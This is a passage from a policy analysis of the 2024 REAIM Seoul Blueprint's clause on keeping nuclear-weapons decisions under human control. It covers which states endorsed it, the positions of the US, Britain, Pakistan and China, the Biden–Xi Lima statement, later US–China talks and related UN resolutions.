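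Verification is a more serious problem, and clearer drafting would not solve it. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot easily tell whether an officer looked at the data before approving an alarm. Governments are also unlikely to open their warning software to rivals, who might look for weaknesses in it. Saltini and Pan (2024) conclude in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that there is "no simple way to verify these commitments", and that without a measurable safety standard they offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

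The proposed method comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. Engineers would start with one fault, such as an AI system falsely reporting a missile attack. They would then estimate the chance that each safeguard misses it, assuming the earlier safeguards have failed, starting with the backup systems and then the operators who check the original data. Multiplying these chances gives the risk that the false report leads to war. Governments would add up the risks from all such faults and keep the total below an agreed limit, for instance one accidental launch in ten million years.

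The method usefully treats the human as one safeguard that can fail, which the Seoul wording does not do. But it needs numbers that may not exist, and Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. Other states could not easily check the result, because it would depend on the same secret systems. The proposal is therefore more useful for keeping each government's own engineers rigorous than for helping rivals police one another.

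A government has reason to keep people in control even when nobody is checking, since a false alarm could start a war that destroys its own country too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore recommends self-imposed limits, while acknowledging that an international agreement would be hard to verify. But Saltini and Pan expect states that feel militarily weaker to accept more risk in exchange for faster decisions.

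Kimball argues that human control of the final decision leaves too much AI in the systems around it, and calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient." Kimball wants governments to keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority, and not to use AI to select targets for nuclear war plans or to revise them during a war. These rules would settle several of the unclear cases in the table. The disconnection would stop a faulty program from firing missiles directly, but an officer could still pass on its false alarm by telephone.

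Some uses of AI could make a mistaken launch less likely. Faster analysis might give a leader extra minutes, and a program that compares separate sensors might expose a false alarm. These benefits are a good reason not to ban AI from warning systems entirely, but they do not justify leaving the limits on its use undefined. A government that uses AI to question an alarm and a government that uses it to hurry a leader towards retaliation could both say they were following the Seoul wording.

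South Korea presented the Blueprint as a starting point. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the document a roadmap for establishing norms, and Foreign Minister Cho urged governments to turn its principles into concrete measures. Harjani objects that the Blueprint gives no guidance on how to do this, and suggests that each of the five co-hosts lead a working group. Su and colleagues also want principles backed by technical standards and national regulation, with stricter requirements for AI that might enter nuclear systems.

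The United States offers some evidence that officials can turn this kind of language into a rule. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) reports that the White House prohibited federal agencies from using AI intended to "remove a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions. An agency lawyer can apply a prohibition more easily than a statement that something is "especially crucial". But the rule uses the Pentagon's 2022 wording, not the Blueprint's. It also depends on what an agency intends, so it may not cover a system that leaves the human in place with nothing useful to do.

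## The 61 endorsing states and what they took on

Sixty-one states, a little under a third of the UN's 193 members, supported the Blueprint when the Seoul summit closed on 10 September 2024. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published that count two days later. Other figures are mostly approximations or later counts. Reuters reported "about 60" on the day, and Cho (2024), in *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, spoke of "more than 60 countries". That autumn, South Korea gave the total as 63 in a statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Two more states had apparently joined after the summit, as the Blueprint's closing line invites states to do, but the statement does not name them.

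The number of governments that attended without endorsing is less certain, but 30 to 35 is a safe range. Lee put it at roughly 30 for Reuters. Lee's earlier story that day, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, said 96 nations had sent government representatives, which would leave 35 that did not endorse. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) gives 96, 61 and 30 together, although they do not add up. Reuters may have based its figure of 30 on the ministerial roundtable, which the ministry said "over 90 states" attended.

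South Korea does not seem to have published a list of the endorsing states, whereas the Dutch government published one after the 2023 summit. The longest partial list is in Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald article that cites the foreign ministry. It names the host, four nuclear-armed states (the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan), and Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and Ukraine. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) adds Germany, and the Asia Pacific Foundation adds Canada. The other three co-hosts, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya, presumably endorsed the text they were presenting, which brings the count to 14 of the 61.

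At least five of the 61 states, including Pakistan, had not supported the 2023 Call to Action. The Dutch list for the Call to Action has 57 names, but one of them is China, which did not endorse the Blueprint, so at most 56 of the earlier supporters can be among the 61.

### The nine nuclear-armed states

| State | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed |
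| United Kingdom | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| France | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Pakistan | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| China | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| India | Did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse |
| Israel | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse |
| Russia | Not invited | Not invited |
| North Korea | Did not endorse | Did not endorse; no report of attendance |

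Four nuclear-armed states endorsed each text, but in 2024 they included Pakistan instead of China. The other three in 2024 were allies that already had a common policy on human control of nuclear weapons. No two nuclear-armed rivals both endorsed the Blueprint, since Russia and China, the rivals of the United States, did not endorse it, and neither did Pakistan's rival India.

Russia's absence is not evidence of its view of the nuclear clause. According to DW, the organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, so it had no opportunity to accept or refuse the text at the summit. North Korea's absence is about as uninformative, because South Korea was the host.

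Israel and India could have endorsed the Blueprint but did not. Israel has never confirmed that it possesses nuclear weapons, which might make any text on decisions to use them awkward to sign. But both governments had also declined to endorse the Call to Action, which does not mention nuclear weapons. The nuclear clause therefore cannot be the whole reason they did not endorse the Blueprint, and it may have played no part.

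### India's "wait and watch"

India's approach is usually described as "wait and watch", a phrase from the essay *AI in Warfare*. The essay was published by CENJOWS, an Indian think tank that works on cooperation between the armed services. It calls the government's approach cautious and notes that India endorsed neither summit document. CENJOWS labels the essay as the writer's personal view, and the Indian government does not seem to have explained its decision in public. The essay should also be read with some care because it lists China among the Blueprint's endorsers, which contradicts the reports from the summit.

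The essay describes India as "a beginner" in military AI, which makes its caution understandable. The government set up a task force in 2018 and, in 2019, a Defence AI Council and an agency to run projects. It has also published a list of 75 priority areas for AI in defence. A government at that stage may not want to accept principles before it knows what it will build. The essay does not list the nuclear clause among its reasons.

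The essay also argues that India should join now rather than wait, so that it can help write the rules instead of asking for changes to finished ones, as it had to with nuclear agreements. The comparison is presumably with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a weapon before 1967. India first tested one in 1974 and has never joined. Because other countries set those nuclear rules without it, India may want to take part this time, or it may distrust any process that a few countries have set up on their own.

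Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads the security and technology programme at the UN's disarmament research institute, told Reuters that going "too fast, too soon" carried a very high risk that many countries would not want to engage. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, acknowledged that "we will never have the whole world on board".

### What the United States, Britain and France accepted

The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already made the commitment in the nuclear clause in 2022, so endorsing it required no change in their policy. They also benefited somewhat, because dozens of governments without nuclear weapons backed the clause in Seoul. They had lost such backing when the clause was dropped from the American-led Declaration in 2023.

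The U.S. Congress put a related policy into law in December 2024, three months after the summit, in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the yearly law that sets defence policy. Under Section 1638, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress listed three ways this could happen: through the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, or damage to the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

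"Positive human actions" most naturally means that a person has to do something to carry an order forward, such as turning a key. On that reading, a system that launched unless somebody objected in time would breach the policy, even with an officer watching it. The statute is clearer here than the Blueprint, where "control and involvement" might include a power of veto. The statute's reference to checking messages is also more specific than anything in the Seoul paragraph, and would apply to software that authenticates launch orders.

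The American statute is narrower than the Seoul clause on the steps before a decision. It protects human action in executing the decision, but not in the warning and analysis that inform it. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI in early warning networks and planning, provided that the military takes "particular care" not to expose its most critical systems. A warning system whose output nobody could question might therefore comply with the statute but not with the Seoul clause.

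The statute is also mild, since Congress wrote "should" and attached no penalty or duty to report. Its advantage over other American statements is that it is harder to undo, because only Congress can repeal it. The White House prohibition on AI intended to remove the human "in the loop" covers informing as well as executing nuclear decisions, but a president can withdraw it without Congress.

No later act seems to have changed this policy. The fiscal 2026 act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The provisions the institute considers most notable created a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess AI models, and neither is specifically about nuclear weapons.

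The bill for fiscal 2027 could go further. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rules emphasise human judgment and ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A summary on the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk mentions limits on certain uses, "such as using AI to decide a nuclear launch". The 2024 statute lacks such a limit because it protects the execution of a president's decision and assumes that the president made it. The new limit would still not cover the use of AI to inform the decision.

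The rules were not yet law in the autumn. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate text under discussion was still the committee's. That month, the Center for American Progress was still pressing for strong limits in the final act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

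Britain restated its policy in 2025, when governments sent the UN Secretary-General their views on military AI. It promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in military AI generally, which varies with the system and the setting. Its one unconditional promise was to ensure "human political control of its nuclear weapons" at all times. That promise is wider than the Seoul clause in one way, because it applies even when nobody is considering using the weapons. But, like the British promise of 2022, it covers authority over the weapons and not the analysis that reaches the prime minister. The three-power paper of 2022 is still the relevant British commitment for the informing stage.

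France's policy is based on the same paper. The General Assembly still cited it as French policy in 2025, and no newer French text seems to have replaced it.

### Pakistan

Pakistan had not joined the 2022 pledge, and no earlier promise by Pakistan about AI in its own nuclear forces seems to be public. But in a statement at the UN before the September 2024 Seoul summit, it warned that new military technologies "in the absence of human control, can heighten nuclear risks". In 2023 it had also proposed military AI as a new agenda item for the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. Pakistani diplomats described the danger as a problem for everyone, without saying what Pakistan would or would not do.

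The Blueprint appears to be the first text in which Pakistan backed human control specifically over nuclear decisions. Pakistan repeated the view in its 2025 submission to the UN, where it noted that some states had publicly committed to "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". The submission is considerably better evidence of Pakistan's position than its endorsement in Seoul, because Pakistan chose to raise the point and wrote the sentence itself.

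In this sentence, Pakistan says that "some states" have made the commitment and supports the principle, but it stops short of pledging that its own forces follow it. The term "nuclear-weapon states" is also ambiguous. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty it means only five countries, and Pakistan is not one of them. Pakistan probably meant every state that has nuclear weapons, since much of its submission concerns dangers in "regions with tense nuclear dynamics", which clearly include its own.

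Pakistan would like a firmer commitment in a different place. It proposed that the Conference on Disarmament negotiate on three measures:

- a commitment to keep human control, and not to replace human judgment, in decisions on using nuclear weapons
- a ban on using AI to manipulate the data in nuclear command systems or to target those systems
- restraint in deploying AI that could start a pre-emptive strike

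The second and third measures reflect Pakistan's greatest worry. Pakistan warns in its submission that AI in surveillance may give a government false confidence that it could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike. The Seoul paragraph does not address that danger. Pakistan made a more specific complaint at the First Committee in October 2025, after the fighting that May. Clearly referring to India, it said that "one nuclear-armed state" had used autonomous munitions and fast missiles "against another", and asked how an AI-driven command system would react to detecting such a missile.

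These worries suggest a motive for endorsing the Blueprint. A norm of human control puts some pressure on India, which had not accepted it, and lets Pakistan present itself as the more responsible of the two. It also constrains Pakistan little as long as nobody verifies compliance. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so any commitment made there would need India's agreement and would not bind Pakistan first. No Pakistani official seems to have given this as the reason, and a sincere fear of accidents would also explain the endorsement.

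If Pakistan took the clause seriously, though, it might give up more than the other three nuclear-armed endorsers. Missiles from India can arrive within minutes, and in May 2025 Pakistan reportedly had less than one minute to assess an incoming missile. That gives it a strong reason to let software make the assessment, but the clause also covers "informing" decisions, so it requires human control and involvement in the assessment if that step is critical. Pakistan's own later wording covers only "decisions", and the Blueprint may be the only text in which it has accepted the broader commitment.

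Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint even though it prefers to deal with the subject at the UN. It told the First Committee that initiatives elsewhere "cannot substitute the legitimacy, inclusivity, and universality of the UN system". It is also one of three nuclear-armed states, with France and the United Kingdom, that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists as endorsing the 2026 text.

### States without nuclear weapons

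For the other 57 states in the original count, the clause mostly concerns other countries' weapons, though some of these states are closely involved with those weapons. Canada runs NORAD, North America's aerospace warning command, jointly with the United States. Canadian officers therefore help judge whether a missile attack is under way, which is part of informing a nuclear decision. Germany keeps aircraft that could deliver American nuclear bombs in a war, under a NATO arrangement, so German crews might help execute such a decision. Both governments endorsed the Blueprint, so the clause has some bearing on what their own personnel do.

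South Korea and Japan have no such role in delivering the weapons but rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. They don't want a software error to start a nuclear war in their region, and they want their enemies to keep believing the promise. The clause helps prevent such a war without weakening the promise, because it limits how the United States reaches and carries out a decision to use nuclear weapons, not when it may use them. Endorsing it is therefore easy for these allies. South Korea went further in 2025 and included the clause almost word for word in its own submission to the UN, changing "especially crucial" to "crucial".

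Endorsing the Blueprint is a harder choice for states that support a complete ban on nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, forbids its members to possess, use or threaten to use them. A member that endorses the Blueprint takes on no new duty, because it has no nuclear forces to control. It can reasonably argue that the weapons exist for now, that an accidental launch would harm its own people too, and that human control lowers the risk until disarmament. A stricter member might object that governments should not advise on the proper way to do something they consider unlawful.

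A full list of names would show which view was more common. If many ban supporters endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but not the Seoul Blueprint, that would support Depp's claim that such states objected to a similar clause in the American Declaration. The totals give only a hint. The number of endorsing states rose from 57 to 61, so not many dropped out unless even more joined.

### What a signature shows about one clause

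Even a complete list of endorsing states would be weak evidence of their views on the nuclear clause, because states endorsed all 20 paragraphs together. REAIM has no equivalent of the UN General Assembly procedure that lets a delegation request a separate vote on a single paragraph, so that governments can record an objection to part of a resolution they support. A government with a small army might have endorsed the Blueprint for paragraph 16, on sharing expertise with countries that lack it, and given little thought to nuclear weapons. A government that did not endorse the Blueprint might have had no objection to paragraph 5.

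The signatures show that none of the 61 states found the clause objectionable enough to reject the whole document. The four nuclear-armed endorsers and South Korea have also made separate national statements, but for most of the others the signature is the only evidence of their position.

Those national statements also show disagreements that don't appear in the common text. South Korea and Pakistan endorsed the same sentence in Seoul. South Korea treats it as a norm to discuss further, and considers legally binding rules on military AI "premature" until states share an understanding of what responsible use means. It wants to proceed step by step. Pakistan treats the sentence as a possible start to negotiations. It wants states to negotiate concrete nuclear measures in Geneva, and it wants a binding treaty against weapons that operate without human control.

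## China's decision not to endorse

The Chinese government does not seem to have publicly explained why it did not endorse the Blueprint. It had endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, and two months after the Seoul summit President Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Several explanations fit parts of this record, but most are inferences.

### What China did and said in Seoul

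Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), Ma told the summit that all countries, especially the major powers, should be prudent and responsible with military AI, respect one another's security concerns, avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race. Ma also encouraged governments to assess risks, train personnel and apply "graded" management, which presumably means stricter rules for riskier systems. Most of these remarks would also fit a speech supporting the Blueprint. The newspaper, which belongs to the Communist Party, reported no remarks by Ma on nuclear weapons.

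Chinese scholars also took part in the summit, so China was plainly not boycotting it. South Korea's foreign ministry invited the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which brought a group of Chinese experts. On the morning of 10 September, the day the summit adopted the Blueprint, CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, spoke about an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI that CISS runs with the Brookings Institution. At noon CISS held its own session on military AI, with guests from Peking University, American University, the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere (CISS 2024).

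On 11 September a Chinese broadcaster asked Mao Ning, spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, for details of the country's participation. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao said that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" and listed its principles: a prudent and responsible attitude, AI for good, putting people first, agile governance and multilateralism. Mao said other parties had recognised these principles well, but did not mention the Blueprint. Reuters and AFP asked about floods, European companies and American tariffs, but the transcript contains no question about why China had not endorsed the document.

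The next day, Global Times complained that "some foreign media including Reuters" had "hyped" the news that China was among roughly 30 nations that attended without backing the Blueprint. The newspaper did not dispute this or explain China's decision. The rest of the article reported Mao's and Ma's remarks.

### What the headlines claimed

The American business magazine Fortune carried an AFP report under a much stronger headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The Blueprint does not ban anything, and AFP itself called it non-binding in the report's opening sentence and noted that it set out no sanctions for violations.

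The word "refuses" also suggests that China rejected the nuclear clause specifically, but states could only accept or decline all 20 paragraphs together. India and Israel also attended without endorsing, so the headline would have fitted them equally well. A reader could easily conclude that China wants to let AI control its nuclear weapons, but no Chinese statement on the summit supports that. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP.

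### The nuclear clause as a reason

GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) made a fuller case that the nuclear clause mattered. The American outlet wrote that the White House had already disclosed China's refusal to commit to keeping nuclear decisions under human control. It quoted Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on the US National Security Council, who had said that summer that "all countries around the world should sign up" to the American policy. But the quoted remarks do not mention China, so the evidence of a Chinese refusal is GZERO's paraphrase.

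The paraphrase is believable. Dean, the State Department official, had publicly invited such a statement in May 2024, and China had not made one by September. Experts had told GZERO Media that China had signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided direct official statements. China had resisted the American request for months and might not have wanted to grant it by endorsing a South Korean document without getting anything in return.

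China may also have disliked the content of the clause. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and wants the other nuclear powers to promise the same. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China* (2024), a statement of China's priorities for the UN, repeated both positions nine days after the summit. The Seoul clause covers how a state reaches and carries out a nuclear decision, but not whether it may strike first. The words "informing and executing" also cover warning and command systems, which China keeps largely secret. Both possible objections are inferences, because the position paper mentions neither REAIM nor military AI.

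China also did not endorse the 2026 REAIM text, which contained no nuclear language. This weakens the explanation that the nuclear clause led to China's decision in 2024, although the clause may have contributed.

### Export controls and the American Declaration

Paragraph 6 of the Blueprint is about keeping military AI from "irresponsible actors". The phrase names no country, but Chinese officials could have read the paragraph as support for US export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly to keep them from the Chinese military.

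China's position paper gives this reading some indirect support. The Chinese government opposes attempts to "abuse the concept of security" in trade and calls on all parties to help developing countries close the gap in AI. It also promises to resubmit a UN resolution on every country's right to use science and technology for peaceful purposes. These complaints are long-standing, and export controls are an obvious target. Still, no Chinese official appears to have linked these complaints to paragraph 6, so this explanation is inferred too.

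The Blueprint acknowledges the American-led Political Declaration on military AI in paragraph 19. China had never endorsed the Declaration and might not have wanted to give a rival's text more standing. This is again an inference, and a fairly weak one, because acknowledging a document is much less than joining it, and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint although it had not joined the Declaration as of March 2024.

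### The United Nations and the summit's hosts

China's preference for the United Nations is the best documented of the possible reasons. The position paper supports the UN as "the main channel in global AI governance" and calls for an international AI agency under it. China also has its own text to promote, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi put forward in October 2023. Mao began the answer about the Seoul summit by mentioning this initiative. China had no such rival document when it endorsed the Call to Action, eight months before Xi's announcement.

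Sources document China's preference for the UN route, but it is an inference that this preference contributed to the decision. China also recommended the UN route at The Hague in 2023 and still endorsed the Call to Action. It does not support every UN text on the subject either, and in 2025 it abstained on a General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command systems.

China may also have distrusted the hosts, since South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom are all military allies of the United States. In its position paper, the Chinese government objects to "bloc formation" and "Cold War mentality", though not in reference to REAIM. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada saw the split in Seoul as a sign of how hard it is to agree on rules for a technology that countries compete to dominate. This explanation is an inference, and like the UN explanation, it is weakened by China's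 endorsement of the 2023 summit's outcome. South Korea and the Netherlands had led that summit too, so of the three allies, only the United Kingdom was new as a co-host.

A combination of reasons fits the dates better than any single one. Officials in Seoul told Lee that the Blueprint was "more action-oriented" than the Call to Action. DW reported that Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the first summit as being about "creating shared understanding" and the second as moving towards action. In 2023 China could endorse a modest text from a forum it did not prefer while giving up almost nothing. By 2024 the forum was producing more detailed texts and China had its own initiative to advance. This would also explain why China stayed out in 2026. But this explanation is a guess about China's motives, and the nuclear clause may have been a further reason.

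### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, for the last time before Biden left office. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the two countries had never made this statement before. He called it an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk, according to an NPR report carried by the radio station WUTC (2024).

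An official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the American account of the nuclear statement, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, although the foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The table compares the Lima wording with the Seoul clause.

| | Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | Lima statement, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who supported it | 61 states, not including China | The American and Chinese presidents |
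| The human role | "human control and involvement" | "human control" |
| What it covers | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | "the decision" |
| The subject | "nuclear weapons employment" | "to use nuclear weapons" |
| Disarmament | "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons" | Not mentioned |

Of the five steps from detection to launch, the Lima statement clearly covers only the fourth, the decision. A government could let software assess warnings and rank the options, with nobody able to question the results, and still say that its leader controlled the decision. American officers might read "the decision" more broadly, as they do "decision-making". Neither government has published a definition of "the decision" for this statement.

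In September 2026 CNN reported that an American military patrol had prepared to intercept and board a merchant ship because intelligence indicated that it was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer rechecked the intelligence report and found that an analyst had prepared it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Chinese state television retold the story in *中美AI “拐点”？* (roughly, "A turning point for US-China AI?", CCTV News, 2026). Officers were in charge of the decision to board throughout, but the information they received was wrong. The same kind of error in a nuclear crisis would fall under the Seoul clause, because the report informed the decision, but not clearly under the Lima statement.

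### What the Lima statement reveals about September

The Lima statement shows that by November 2024 China had no objection in principle to saying that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This makes it hard to argue that China stayed out of the Blueprint to keep the option of an automated launch. But it does not show that China would have accepted the Seoul clause, which calls for considerably more.

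Either China or the United States could have proposed the narrower wording, or both could have wanted it because it was simple. American officials had often used the narrow version. Dean spoke in May only of humans making the decision, and Chhabra spoke that summer of "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". If Beijing had insisted on removing "informing and executing", its objection to the Seoul clause would have been about scope.

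Lima differed from Seoul in several other ways. The two presidents spoke as equals, without American allies as hosts, and their statement did not mention "irresponsible actors" or the Political Declaration. China could also put its own language beside the nuclear sentence. In the next sentence of the White House's account, the leaders call for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which closely resembles the Chinese principle that Ma and Mao had stated in September. So nobody can tell from the Lima statement which feature of the Blueprint deterred China.

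The Lima meeting was not a UN forum, so China's preference for the UN is evidently not absolute. China's position may also have changed in the two months between the meetings. Xi had a reason to compromise in November, because Beijing wanted a smooth transition to the incoming Trump administration. Agreeing to a single sentence on nuclear weapons was also a small concession.

### The American and Chinese line up to December 2026

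Neither government has publicly abandoned the Lima statement. CCTV News repeated it in October 2026 as part of the history of US-China talks on AI, in wording almost identical to the American version. State television does not make policy, but it probably would not list a commitment that Beijing no longer accepted. The Trump administration has kept the American policy of having a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions.

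In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. When Xi visited Washington that September, the governments established a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages from both governments' statements. The passages are nearly identical, and neither mentions nuclear weapons.

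Commentators compared the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Kevin Rudd of the US-based Asia Society told Chinese television that he understood the channel was already working. If an AI system caused a dangerous misunderstanding, each side could use the channel to ask the other what had happened, but it does not limit how either side uses AI in its nuclear forces.

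During the same visit, Xi said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to the Chinese account of the talks cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). He repeated the phrase on 19 November 2026, when the presidents met in Shenzhen. The official Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; 杨 and 王, 2026), states that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The phrase is far broader than the Lima statement because it applies to all AI, but it is also vaguer, and the report mentions neither nuclear weapons nor military decisions.

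The American account of the Shenzhen meeting was more specific. The day after, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI. He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters report reproduced in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

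If Bessent's account is accurate, the two governments have extended the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. A nuclear attack would count as a major military operation, but requiring humans to be "involved" is weaker than requiring human "control". Bessent also spoke at one point of decisions that the technology "makes", with humans taking part. That gives the machine a larger role than the Lima statement does, in which humans control the decision.

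The Chinese report does not confirm the agreement Bessent described, and the two governments have differed over such details before. In September the White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's statement on the same meeting still called it AI. Bessent may have been describing a real understanding that Beijing chose not to publicise, or he may have read a more precise meaning into Xi's general phrase. Until China publishes something similar, it is safer to conclude that both governments support human control of AI in general terms, and that only the Lima statement commits them both on nuclear weapons.

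Neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work as of 28 November, when Udinmwen (2026) reported on it in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the presidents did agree in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan could include nuclear command and control, but neither government has said it will.

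Researchers are working on proposals. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) sets out American and Chinese perspectives on steps the two countries could take. In November, Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, began a project on nuclear risk and new technology to look specifically for measures Beijing might accept. Its *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing one. The centre thinks cooperation may be easier on AI and nuclear weapons than on other nuclear questions, partly because armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date within months. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20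 summit in Miami.

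## The wording at the United Nations and in the Global Commission's report, 2024 to 2025

Within weeks of the Seoul summit, South Korea and the Netherlands introduced a resolution on military AI at the UN General Assembly, but they left out the Blueprint's nuclear clause. A year later, Mexico put forward a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. It won nearly twice as many votes as the Blueprint had endorsements, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

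### The South Korean and Dutch resolutions

UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239 began as a draft dated 16 October 2024, five weeks after the Seoul summit. The sponsors named on the draft include all five governments that hosted the summit, as well as France and the United States. Among these sponsors are three of the four nuclear-armed states that had just endorsed the Blueprint.

The UN General Assembly's final text, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), does not contain the word "nuclear" or mention REAIM. The closest passage, in the preamble, refers to safeguards on "human judgment and control over the use of force". This wording resembles paragraph 9(e) of the Blueprint, which covers military AI in general. The text keeps Seoul's general language on the human role but omits its stricter standard for nuclear weapons.

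Neither government seems to have explained the omission. The UN General Assembly's practice of voting on single paragraphs may have contributed. In 2025 delegations voted separately on more than a dozen paragraphs of the follow-up resolution. A nuclear paragraph might have drawn objections from China and from supporters of a nuclear ban, and a separate vote would have put those objections on record. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 without a nuclear paragraph on 24 December 2024, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

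In the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI. Britain, Pakistan and South Korea used their 2025 replies to restate their positions on human control of nuclear weapons.

The Assembly adopted the follow-up, resolution 80/58, on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The nuclear clause does not seem to have returned. In the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate describes three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026 as the main new element. None of the governments that explained their votes on the draft mentioned nuclear weapons.

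Some did complain about its treatment of human control in general. Mexico voted in favour but regretted the resistance to clear language on the subject, and Egypt wanted stronger wording. Mexico also objected to a passage that seemed to credit talks among small groups of like-minded countries, and to the phrase "responsible use", because UN members had never agreed on what it meant.

Russia, which had also opposed resolution 79/239, voted against the draft. It argued that the draft promoted a Western idea of responsible use and favoured exclusive gatherings, especially the REAIM summits, whose organisers had left Russia out.

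Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against the 2025 one, warning of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The American delegation added that it welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN, so its objection was at least partly to the forum. Burundi, Israel and North Korea cast the other three votes against.

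### The Global Commission's call for a binding rule

The Global Commission, or GC REAIM, dealt with nuclear weapons more directly. *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Secretary-General earlier in 2025, records that a number of the commission's members saw AI in nuclear command, control and communications as "a red line that must not be crossed". It also applauds the nuclear-armed states that had committed to human decision-making. The paper says that the commission contributed to the Blueprint but does not specify which parts, so the commission is another possible source of the nuclear clause.

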